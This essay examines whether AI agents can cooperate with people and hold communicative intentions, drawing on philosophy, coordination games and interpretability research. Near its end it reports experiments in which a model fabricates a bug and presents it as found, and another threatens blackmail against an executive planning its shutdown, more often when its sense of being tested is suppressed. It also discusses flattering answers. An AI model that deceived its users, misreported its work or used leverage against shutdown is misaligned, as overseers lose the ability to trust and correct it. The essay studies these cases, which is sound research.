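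A chatbot talking about Madrid from its training data can't easily meet these conditions, since neither the model nor its user is responding to the city. An agent working on a user's folder can meet them more easily. If it says that the folder contains three files, the user can check, or add a fourth and see whether the agent changes its answer. The agent can also point out a file that she has missed. Both are then responding to the same files and to each other. Davidson would still have asked how the agent acquired the word "file", and whether it grasps that it could be wrong. The second requirement may be too strong, since it also rules out animals, as he accepted, and probably infants.

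### How far a Davidsonian description can go

Davidson's later work gave convention an even smaller role. His favourite example was Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she wants to say "a nice arrangement of epithets". Davidson held that if her listeners understand her as she intends, her words mean what she intends on this occasion. Stone and Stojnić would say that her words keep their dictionary meanings, just as "rats" does when the quiz contestant says it.

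Koťátko asks whether a model could respond to Mrs Malaprop as Davidson recommends, and he tries to describe how without mentioning beliefs or intentions. The model assigns "derangement" and "epitaphs" a very low probability in a conversation about a poem. It replaces them with the most similar words that would be likely there, then continues from the corrected sentence. Its reply might be a question about which of the epithets she finds most striking. We would credit a person who gave this reply with understanding her.

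Koťátko then reverses the example. Pavel says that Martial wrote excellent epigrams, knowing that Karel confuses epigrams with epitaphs and hoping that Karel's reply will amuse the company. Pavel means one thing and wants Karel to understand another, so intention and interpretation do not match, but his sentence clearly has a meaning. Koťátko takes this to show that Davidson's account leaves something out. He adds that a system set up to win approval could learn the same trick from records of how Karel and the others have reacted before.

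Koťátko's arguments concern what such a system could do, and he reports no trials of his own. They show that a model could handle both standard and nonstandard uses of words without anyone having to credit it with intentions. This doesn't establish that the model has none, because he thinks a similar description fits people when they chat without thinking, saying whatever usually gets a good response. An interpretationist can accept all of this, since any speaker can also be described at a lower level. She cares about whether describing the speaker in terms of beliefs and intentions lets us predict more with less effort.

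Koťátko predicts that once people routinely question AI systems, argue with them and follow their suggestions, it will become absurd to deny that the systems make assertions. He points out that "assertion", unlike "covid", is not an expert's term that scientists could correct. He may be right about the word, but Lederman and Mahowald note that ancient thinkers may have found it natural to say that apples want to fall, and they were still wrong about why apples fall.

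### Block's lookup table

The standard objection to relying on behaviour alone is based on a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster.

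Nobody could build Block's machine. If a person could say any of 10,000 things at each turn of a 20-turn conversation, the machine would need a stored reply for each of 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible conversations, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block could answer that the machine only has to be possible in principle to refute the claim that having a mind simply is behaving in a certain way. The size of the table matters much more to Cappelen and Dever, who treat behaviour as evidence. Since no such machine exists, nobody has a reason to suspect that they are talking to one.

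An interpretationist must either accept that the machine thinks or require that its behaviour come about in the right way, in which case being interpretable is no longer enough. Pelczar defends a view of the first kind in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that the right relation between inputs and outputs is sufficient for a mind, whatever internal structure supports it. Lederman and Mahowald's three tests also seem to imply that the machine thinks, because nobody could predict its replies by searching the table, but it would be easy to predict them by treating the machine as a well-informed person.

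Language models are not lookup tables. A table that covers 20 turns of conversation has no entry for turn 21, and its entries about rain don't help with a question about snow. Millière and Buckner point out that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount of that data, so they must be doing something more general than retrieval. A sceptic could still make the more modest claim that models do well on cases close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. If so, an interpretation that works for familiar requests may fail for unusual ones.

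### Competence by degree and by domain

Interpretationism can allow for such failures. People shiver, misspeak and remember things that never happened, yet they still have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald extend this point to models. If a model invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, it may still be useful to say that the model believes it, since this predicts that the model will say her office is in Cambridge. If the model's further answers about Lu contradict one another, it is no longer useful to say that it has beliefs about her, and if that happened on every subject, it would have no beliefs at all. Millière and Buckner describe a related worry that models' answers can change with the wording of the prompt, which makes it harder to credit them with stable beliefs.

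Someone who works with a model therefore needs an interpretation that holds for the task at hand. A chatbot may answer questions about museums just as a person who knew the facts would, yet promise to send a reminder when it has no way of sending one. The hypothesis that it intends to send the reminder predicts that one will arrive, and none does. Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mind, and they point out that children perform badly all the time. That is a fair reply about minds in general, but their argument moves from the claim that a system answers questions to the claims that it knows things and has intentions. A user who reasoned this way from the chatbot's answers about museums would wrongly rely on it to send the reminder.

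Cooperation also requires the human and the agent to interpret each other. Davidson's "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" distinguishes the prior theory a listener brings to a conversation from the passing theory she forms during it. Two people can start with different prior theories and still communicate if they arrive at the same passing theory. A user might say "clean up" to mean tidying, while the agent takes it to mean deleting. She can try the request on a copy of the folder, see what the agent does and correct it. If the agent then tidies the real folder, and the next one too, she can predict its behaviour by treating it as having learned what she means. If it goes back to deleting, she can interpret it well enough when it describes a folder, but not when she asks it to clean one up.

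## How much language cooperation needs

People often cooperate without talking. Two strangers carrying a pram down a flight of steps, for instance, watch each other's pace and adjust to it. If cooperation can work like this, competence in language might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to be a good partner. Researchers disagree about what the strangers need in order to cooperate, and so about whether a machine could have it.

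### Tomasello on shared goals and attention

The psychologist Michael Tomasello argued in *Origins of Human Communication* (2008) that language grew out of shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal together and attend to the same thing together. On his account, our ancestors could do this before they had any words, and infants still can before they learn to speak. He thinks pointing and miming came first, and that people later built conventional languages on them.

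Some of Tomasello's evidence compares infants with apes. If an adult hides something in one of several containers and points to the right one, infants of about fourteen months generally use the hint. Chimpanzees look where the adult is pointing but tend to choose at random. They do better if the adult strains to reach the container, which suggests that they can tell what someone is trying to get. Tomasello thinks they don't expect anyone to help them, so a helpful gesture makes no sense to them. In another study, Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had an adult stop halfway through a joint task or game. Every child, at 18 to 24 months, tried at least once to bring the adult back in. None of the chimpanzees did, though the study had only three.

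Language models learn language from text without first sharing anything with anyone. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, objects that they "skip over these foundational steps" and so learn the patterns of language without the social abilities beneath it. If that is right, fluent output is no basis for partnership. But Tomasello's evidence is about how people acquire language, and it doesn't show that this is the only way. Similarly, a calculator adds correctly without ever having counted objects, which is how children learn to add.

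### Bratman's conditions for shared activity

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of what sharing a goal involves. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), he discusses two people who paint a house together. Roughly, they must meet these conditions:

1. Each intends that they paint the house together.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and by plans that fit together. If one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, their plans don't fit.
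3. All this is common knowledge between them.
4. Each responds to what the other intends and does as the work goes on.
5. Each is prepared to help the other with their part if necessary.

The second condition excludes coercion. A gangster who locks someone in the boot of his car and drives to New York may intend that they go there together, but he does not intend for the victim's own intention to play any part. The last condition excludes two singers who each perform their half of a duet but would enjoy hearing the other fail.

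This standard is demanding because each partner needs intentions about the other's intentions, as well as common knowledge. Small children play together long before they seem able to think about other people's minds in this way. Bratman later presented his conditions as sufficient for shared activity, which leaves open that there may be other ways to achieve it. A machine that does not meet these conditions might therefore still be some kind of partner.

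### The minimal view

Strasser (2015), in *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?*, argues that a participant in a joint action may need much less. Her conditions are roughly these:

1. Its behaviour is directed at a goal, even if it has no intentions in the full sense.
2. It can anticipate what its partner will do.
3. It can adjust its own behaviour to fit.

She thinks it may not need joint attention or a theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others.

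In *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, Butterfill and Pacherie (2020) show how far such abilities could go by inventing a series of creatures, each slightly more capable than the last. The first, Alphonso, can tell what others are trying to do but knows nothing about their minds. He finds one of his kin pushing a boulder that blocks their path and joins in. They fall into a rhythm and rock the boulder until it gives way.

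Harvesting fruit is harder, because several trees may be equally good and one creature can't manage alone. Alphonso starts on one tree as if help were coming. The others can see what he is trying to do, which makes that tree more attractive to them. If nobody comes, he tries something else. This works when he loses little by waiting alone, as in Ken's trip to the Tate when c is close to 0.

Attacking a dangerous pig is a bad idea unless others join in. People could rely on common knowledge that everyone will, but Butterfill and Pacherie's hypothetical hunter, Alphonso, has no idea what anyone knows. Instead, he attacks only if the pig is making so much noise that everybody nearby must have noticed it. This rule fails if there are two noisy pigs. Some of his descendants, Beki's kin, cry out and point in frustration, which happens to draw attention to one of the pigs. Over time they learn to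 do this on purpose, which gives them something like communication, although they use it only to get others to act.

The creatures eventually reach a limit. Later generations learn to give false alarms to scare competitors away from food, so it becomes useful to know who is sincere. They also coordinate large hunts through routines that change slowly, so when one of them discovers a better method, they cannot take advantage of it without planning. Butterfill and Pacherie do not claim that any real animal developed this way. Their story shows that a good deal of cooperation is possible without words or common knowledge, and it suggests when partners would start to need more.

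### One task under both standards

Suppose a user and an agent are sorting a folder of scanned receipts. She renames the ones that are hard to read, and the agent files the rest by month. The agent meets the minimal conditions for cooperation if it works towards a sorted folder, expects her to rename certain files, and leaves those files alone until she has finished. It could do this without exchanging messages with her.

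Bratman's conditions raise further questions. If the agent could finish sooner by giving every file a number, will it notice that this would ruin her part of the work? If she falls behind, will it offer to take some of her files? If the tax office moves the deadline forward, will it suggest a new division of labour? An agent that did all this would behave much like one that met Bratman's conditions, but a sceptic could still deny that it intends anything. It is also unclear what she would be committed to in return, since she has little reason to help the agent except to get her receipts sorted.

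Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, propose that some interactions of this kind are neither tool use nor fully social. Future language models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions, where the partners contribute different abilities. For example, when an adult and a toddler tidy up toys, the adult may have the whole plan in mind while the toddler just puts blocks in a box, but it still seems natural to say that they are tidying up together.

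Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, classify interactions partly by who sets the goal. They call an interaction cooperation when the human and the machine share a goal that the human has defined, and the human has not anticipated everything the machine might do. They reserve "social partnership" for agents that are generally on a par. Under this scheme, the user and the agent cooperate but are not social partners. Schmidt and Loidolt warn that calling a machine a partner can lead people to expect things it lacks, such as an appreciation of agreements.

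The two standards suit different parts of the job. As long as the receipts are routine, the user can learn most of what she needs to know by checking whether the agent meets the minimal conditions. If half the receipts turn out to be her sister's, she needs an agent that can revise the plan with her, and its record of filing receipts by month is weak evidence that it can.

### Chater's proposal for a social machine

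Chater suggests that a machine would need virtual bargaining to work with people in unfamiliar situations. In virtual bargaining, each partner works out what the partners would agree on if they negotiated, and then carries out his or her part of that agreement without any actual negotiation.

The clearest illustration is a game devised by Jennifer Misyak and colleagues. Each of three boxes contains either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them points. The sender sees the contents and places a single token on one box, and the receiver then decides which boxes to open. If both know there is one banana and two scorpions, the sender puts the token on the banana. But if both know there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically put it on the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. The token's meaning reverses, although the players have never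 met or discussed what it means.

In the game with two bananas, a token on a banana leads the receiver safely to one banana, while a token on the scorpion leads to two. If the players had been able to talk beforehand, they would therefore have agreed to mark the scorpion. The explanation also predicts when senders won't mark the scorpion. If the receiver can open only one box, both conventions earn one banana, and the sender goes back to marking a banana. Marking the scorpion also becomes much less common if the sender knows that the receiver doesn't know how many bananas there are. Unlike Lewis's sexton and Revere, these players have no habit or precedent to rely on, so they must work out a code on the spot.

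According to Chater, a machine would need to do roughly the following:

1. Start from what both partners know, including which signals are available and what the partners want.
2. Leave out anything that only one of them knows, since reasoning from it could lead them to different answers.
3. Find the convention or plan they would agree on.
4. Do its own part, expecting the partner to have reasoned the same way.

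A program can do this in the banana game, where the possible signals and contents fit on a short list, but ordinary life has no such list. Chater acknowledges that a general version would need a better theory of bargaining than game theory now provides, especially when the partners' interests conflict.

He doubts that models trained on text could learn to reason like this, partly because there is no large record of such wordless exchanges and partly because people manage them even when the problem is new. Some of his evidence comes from GPT-3, which said the sun has one eye when asked how many it has. That answer tells us little about current models. His banana game is still a useful kind of test because the researcher can change what each partner knows and see whether the signal changes too.

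### Repeated games with and without messages

Experiments with much simpler machines show that cooperation can require few words. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah et al., 2018) compared 25 algorithms in repeated two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the algorithms played one another, only one, called S++, performed well by every measure.

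S++ has a set of strategies, such as one that cooperates and punishes a partner who does not. It also has an aspiration level α, the average payoff it is trying to achieve. It considers only strategies that could earn at least α and follows one of them for m rounds. If its average payoff over those rounds is R, it then updates its aspiration:

α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose each player gets a payoff of 3 a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. If α starts at 3, λᵐ is 0.9 and both players defect for m rounds, α falls to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so S++ will now accept a slightly lower payoff.

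S++ was less successful with people. In an initial study of four games, people and S++ reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds. People paired with each other also failed to cooperate consistently.

Crandall and colleagues then added messages in a new version, S#. Each of its strategies comes with rules for what to say, and S# favours strategies that fit its partner's proposals. In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games with each other and with S# without being told who their partner was. In some conditions, players could start each round by sending messages from a fixed list of 19, which included proposals, praise and threats. Messages doubled the proportion of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Participants rated S#'s intentions about as clear as those of human partners, and many could not tell whether they had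 played with a person or S#.

Communication mattered less between machines. Two copies of S++ that could not exchange messages cooperated about as often as two people who could. People and S# needed messages partly because neither could otherwise identify the other's strategy quickly.

Nineteen stock messages were enough because both players already knew the available actions and what each was worth, so a message only had to identify one of a few plans. S# also based its messages on the strategy it was about to follow, so it usually did what it proposed, while many people broke their word. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if they had kept their promises and maintained cooperation once they had established it.

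This is strong evidence for the minimal view, at least in such games. In the 2017 preprint of the study, Crandall and colleagues stress that S# does not use complex models of its opponent or higher-order theories of mind. But S# would not meet Bratman's standard. Its underlying algorithm, S++, may start with bullying strategies and switch to fair ones only when those fail, and it keeps exploiting partners who let it. Its cooperation therefore depends on the partner's ability to resist, which makes it poorly suited to a user who relies on an agent for work she cannot do herself.

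### What disclosure did to cooperation

People's willingness to cooperate also depends on what they think their partner is. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another person or S++, without messages. They told about half the participants in each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

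People who played with the machine cooperated in 46% of their decisions, compared with 41% for those who played with a person. The machine did better mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a machine, whether or not it was. This was enough to cancel the machine's advantage when players were told they were playing with a machine.

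The belief made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's earlier behaviour. The machine's later good behaviour did not remove the prejudice. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that data suggested people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but these participants behaved much like those who had learned only that their partner was a bot.

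The study is from 2019, before most people had used a capable AI assistant, so the penalty may be different now. It also measured cooperation with a silent player in a game where players could gain by defecting, whereas a user who asks an agent to sort her receipts has no such incentive. Still, the result shows that a cooperative strategy is not enough when the partner can respond to what she thinks the agent is. Passing as human can produce more cooperation, but the person and the agent then lack common ground about the fact that it is a machine, which the person would probably want to know.

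### Agents trained with copies of themselves

Partners in the games that Crandall and colleagues studied had partly conflicting interests, but machines can also fail to cooperate with people when everyone wants the same outcome. Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They take turns playing cards or giving limited hints about colour or number, and the team scores up to 25 points by building five stacks in order. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) made the game a standard test for AI and distinguished playing with familiar partners from playing with strangers.

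Researchers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. The agents become extremely good at Hanabi, but partly by developing private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which the hint "blue" comes to mean "play your leftmost card". Training rewards this code because all the copies share it, but a person who hears "blue" thinks about blue cards. This is Lewis's problem of mismatched conventions, and more practice with copies does not fix it.

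*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two players who must choose the same one of ten levers without talking. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and one gives 0.9. Copies trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so agents from separate training runs may have settled on different ones. If each settled on one at random, they match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if they both chose the 0.9 lever.

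Their method, other-play, trains agents to find such solutions. If J(π₁, π₂) is the score when the players follow strategies π₁ and π₂, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping blue with red. A code in which only "blue" means "play the leftmost card" fails when the partner's colours have been swapped, so the agent learns not to use it. In preliminary trials, agents trained this way scored higher with people than the best self-play agents did.

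Overcooked presents a similar problem without any hints. Two cooks share a kitchen and have to put onions in a pot, cook soup and serve it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) reports that agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did much worse than agents trained to play with that model. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. The better agents did better mostly because they adapted to what the human did.

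*PopGen* (2026) paired agents with simulated cooks who would do only part of the job, and the self-play agent failed to adapt to either kind. When the partner served soup but never fetched onions, the agent put no onions in the pot either, so there was nothing to serve. When the partner filled the pot but did not start it, the agent never started it either and instead fetched a dish about 22 times per game, though no soup was cooking. An agent trained with a more varied set of partners put about five onions in the pot per game with the cook who only served. It still did poorly with the cook who only filled the pot, with less than one soup served per game.

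Training with varied partners has become a common remedy. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports better results when the kitchens vary too. Methods that trained in a single kitchen broke down across 100 new ones. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents trained with varied and imperfect partners coordinated better with real people and collided with them less. Agents still generally scored lower with people than with other agents, which the paper attributes to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

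Progress is hard to measure because trials with people are expensive. Researchers increasingly use programs that imitate recorded human play, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes. For Hanabi, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) supplies imitators built from more than 100,000 human games and tests a language model, DeepSeek-R1, alongside agents trained for the game. Such imitators are a better test than copies of the agent, but because they rely only on past games, they may not adapt as a person might when a partner does something strange. By 2026, researchers had reduced the failures, but much of the evidence still came from simulated people.

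Grice's ideas are useful even in a game with so few words. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes an earlier Hanabi study in which one agent chose hints for both their literal content and what they would imply to a partner. Of the participants paired with it, 41% thought their teammate was human, compared with 24% for an agent that chose hints differently. People apparently noticed when a hint seemed to have a purpose, although an agent that seems human does not necessarily score well.

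### Language-model agents that talk but miss the best deal

Agents built on language models have the opposite strengths. They share English with their partners from the start and can say almost anything they need to. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested whether that is enough for cooperation. Two agents play a game of four rounds, buying materials from a common supply for private projects. A project might need three units of wood and two of stone and earn 50 points. Each agent can send the other up to five messages before both buy at the same time. If their combined order for any material exceeds the supply, both get nothing.

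Yao and colleagues varied how far the agents' interests conflict. Compatibility is M/(V₁ + V₂), where V₁ and V₂ are the most that each agent could earn by itself and M is the most they could earn together. If each could earn 100 points by itself, a compatibility of 1 means they can earn 200 together, so neither has to give anything up, while 0.5 means they can earn only 100 between them. The researchers used only problems that every model could solve alone when it had all the information.

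Across 720 games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, talking helped a great deal. In games with the most conflict, pairs of the same model earned 63.2% of the best possible joint score when they could talk and 18.0% when they could not. But even when their interests were fully compatible, such pairs found the best joint solution in only 70.2% of rounds. Yao and colleagues identify four ways in which the agents failed:

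- **Missing history.** When one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds, the rate of best solutions fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini. Claude did slightly better without the history, perhaps because it talked for longer.
- **Sticking with an early plan.** When a pair had stayed within the supply but could have done better, it made exactly the same purchases again in 29.2% of cases.
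- **Splitting equally.** The agents asked for equal amounts of a material in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds fell short of the best solution. Equal shares look fair but ignore what each project needs.
- **Losing track of agreements.** The agents asked for more than the supply in 15.7% of rounds. A language model that reviewed the transcripts judged that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of those rounds. Sometimes an agent proposed a split, got its partner's consent and then worked out a new plan as if the conversation had not happened.

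The reviewing model agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the last figure is approximate. The agents may also have abandoned some agreements deliberately. When interests conflict, the best joint solution can give one agent much less than the other, and an agent may reasonably refuse it. The agents could have taken turns getting the larger share, but they did so in all four rounds in only 2.2% of the games where the projects stayed the same. The results from compatible games are clearer evidence of a coordination problem, since neither agent had to sacrifice anything.

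The pair still found the best solution at least once in 81.7% of games. Yao and colleagues did not test pairs of people or the strongest models available, so the study does not show whether people would do better or whether stronger models would fail in the same way.

In another test, GPT-5 mini and Qwen were each given full details of the other's projects. Harmful equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds, but sticking with a poor plan became more common, rising from 23.1% to 46.7%, and the rate of abandoned agreements hardly changed. Besides this information, the agents evidently needed to keep improving the plan and then do what they had agreed.

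S# did what it said it would because the same strategy produced its messages and its moves. Nothing guarantees that a language-model agent will do what it agreed to, however well it words the agreement. In a game like this one, a separate program could partly make up for this by comparing the agreed quantities with those the agents are about to buy.

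## Whether anything in a language model works like a communicative intention

Anyone who read the code of S#, the program that played repeated games with people, could see which strategy a message served. A language model has no such labelled strategies, so researchers have to look at what happens inside the network while it writes to find out whether it has anything like the communicative intentions that Grice described.

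### What would count

Suppose Maggy wants Ken to take an umbrella, so she tells him, "It's going to rain." If this want is the intention behind her words, three things should be true of it:

1. She had it before she spoke.
2. It is about Ken, and what he will think or do.
3. It controls her wording. If she had wanted him to stay at home, or if he understood only German, she would have said something else.

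Grice required more than this, since Ken's recognition of her aim also had to help bring about the effect. But anyone who weakens his account so that toddlers count as speakers can hardly demand much more than this from a machine.

At each token position, a model keeps a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to extract information from this vector. However, a probe may find information that the model never uses. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the model's text changes.

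### Planning what to write

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When they gave it a line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To find out whether it picked the rhyme before writing that line or only near the end, the researchers broke its internal vectors down into features, which are patterns that tend to be active when a text involves a particular thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

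The researchers then suppressed these features and added one for "green", which changed the word the model was likely to end on. This worked only when they intervened at the line break. In 25 other poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The plan also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".

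So a state came before the words and controlled them, but it was about a word in the poem rather than anyone who might read it.

Models do not always plan this way. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. A probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the rhyme. A good rhyme or a successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model planned.

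Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a more general method, the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a model is ready to say at a given moment, including words it never goes on to say. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the vector there affects the final layer on average:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

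Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average covers many positions in a thousand text samples. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and passing the result through the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. A word ranks high if the vector tends to lead the model to say it across many contexts, even if the model is not about to say it in this one.

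The researchers can also swap one word for another inside the vector. Given a line about a soldier marching into the night, the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", it wrote "morning light". In another test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of the item into the part that the lens picks out and the rest. Swapping the lens part put a new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%, although the lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation.

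These states do not control everything about the wording. When the researchers replaced the state for "Spanish" with the one for "French" after a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. Anthropic reports that fluent, grammatical speech mostly does not involve these states. They could still work like intentions, because Maggy's wish for Ken to take an umbrella doesn't control her grammar either.

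### Owning and disowning words

People notice when their words don't match what they meant to say. The quiz contestant who said "rats" instead of "cats" would probably say she hadn't meant it if someone repeated the word to her. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models do something similar.

The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and then asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When the researchers also added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal states at a point before the word appeared, the model tended to answer that it was intentional. This is possible because a model's later computations can use vectors from earlier positions. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect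 most strongly.

This is evidence that a model can check its words against an earlier state. It doesn't show that such a state normally controls the wording, because the researchers had chosen the word. The state also wasn't about the person reading the answer.

Models also describe their internal states unreliably. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated a related test on large open models, asking them to detect concepts injected into their internal states. The models could often tell that something was unusual without knowing what it was, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detected a moderate share of injected concepts with no false alarms, and did best when acting as the assistant they were posttrained to be. A model that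 can tell it did not intend a word may still be wrong about what it did intend, though neither result refutes the experiment with "bread", which used a different task.

An odd answer can still reflect something real inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 claim to have detected an implanted thought when they had not implanted one. Its most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question.

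A model can also register a conflict without mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer with the option it had not preferred. "BUT", something like an objection, appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they started its answer with a factual error or a choice that plainly contradicted someone else's stated views, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

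### States that concern the hearer

Some of the states the lens reveals do concern the user. In one example, a user wrote that their pain had gone after they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, which is a dangerous overdose. While the model was still reading the message, the lens's top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, they included "safe" instead. The base model, before posttraining, showed words like "pain" and "now" for both doses.

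A warning is meant to affect the person who hears it, so this comes close to an intention in Grice's sense. But a model could judge that a dose is dangerous without aiming to make the user realise it. The evidence also comes from reading the model's states without changing them, so it doesn't show whether those states controlled the reply.

Deception might provide better evidence, because a liar wants someone to believe something. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. When the model wrote "add", "fake" appeared in the lens, before the model's text contained any word suggesting deceit.

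In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening". When Gurnee and colleagues removed states about the situation being artificial, with words such as "fictional" and "scenario", blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. This shows that recognising the test affected what the model did, but it doesn't show what "threatening" contributed.

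An experiment on honesty provides the best evidence that a state of this kind affects what a reader learns. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had made up a bug, and asked it for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Scores ranged from 0 for admitting the bug was made up to 1 for presenting it as real, and training lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the states associated with words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's average to 0.22, but made no difference to the untrained model.

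Those states helped determine whether the reader found out about the fake bug. Honesty, though, is a general way of dealing with readers, whereas a communicative intention is an aim to get a particular reader to believe a particular thing. The lens is poorly suited to finding such an aim because it produces a list of single words. If it showed "user", "believe" and "bug", the model might be aiming to make the user believe that there is a bug, or it might have noticed that the user already believes it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not show how the concepts are related.

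### Grasping what the user wants

A state about the hearer might also represent what the hearer wants. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people who were sharing something they had made and wanted either recognition or criticism. The two versions of each message differed only in the opening, where the sender either expressed pride in the work or asked for blunt feedback. Both ended with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

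Kwon trained a probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on an eighth. It identified the sender's intention essentially every time in all six models, from four families. A classifier that used only the words in the message did no better than chance. The probe was still 87–95% accurate when the sender merely implied what they wanted, for example by saying the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. A classifier using only the words was 65% accurate on those messages.

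Three of the six models nevertheless did not reliably act on this information. They withheld unsolicited feedback only 57–65% of the time when the sender wanted recognition, compared with 82–93% for the other three. Kwon then adjusted the internal states of the weaker models in a direction associated with wanting recognition, which raised their rates to 85–98%. For one of them, an explicit instruction about what the sender wanted worked nearly as well, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate from 65% to 45%.

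Kwon's study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the models are small by current standards. The adjustment was also crude, since in two of the models it removed most of the criticism that other senders had explicitly asked for. When Kwon tried to distinguish people who wanted support from people who wanted practical help, the probe still did better than chance, but adjusting the states had no more effect than random changes did.

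Kwon's study is about understanding someone else's intention, which is different from having one. But its results show that a model can have relevant information about its partner before it replies and still not use it. Finding such information in a model is therefore not enough to show that the information controls the wording of the reply.

### From optimising to intending

One might argue that training gives language models communicative intentions. Feedback training favours replies that people rate highly, and people tend to prefer replies that inform and help them. So perhaps a model chooses its words to inform and help, much as a chess program chooses moves to win.

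Stone and Stojnić reply that this may be the wrong kind of goal. Training scores text, and it won't necessarily favour text that consistently conveys one particular message. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and says she thinks it is P. A flattering agent might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. It says "Yes" because the word tends to please people, even when it makes no sense as an answer.

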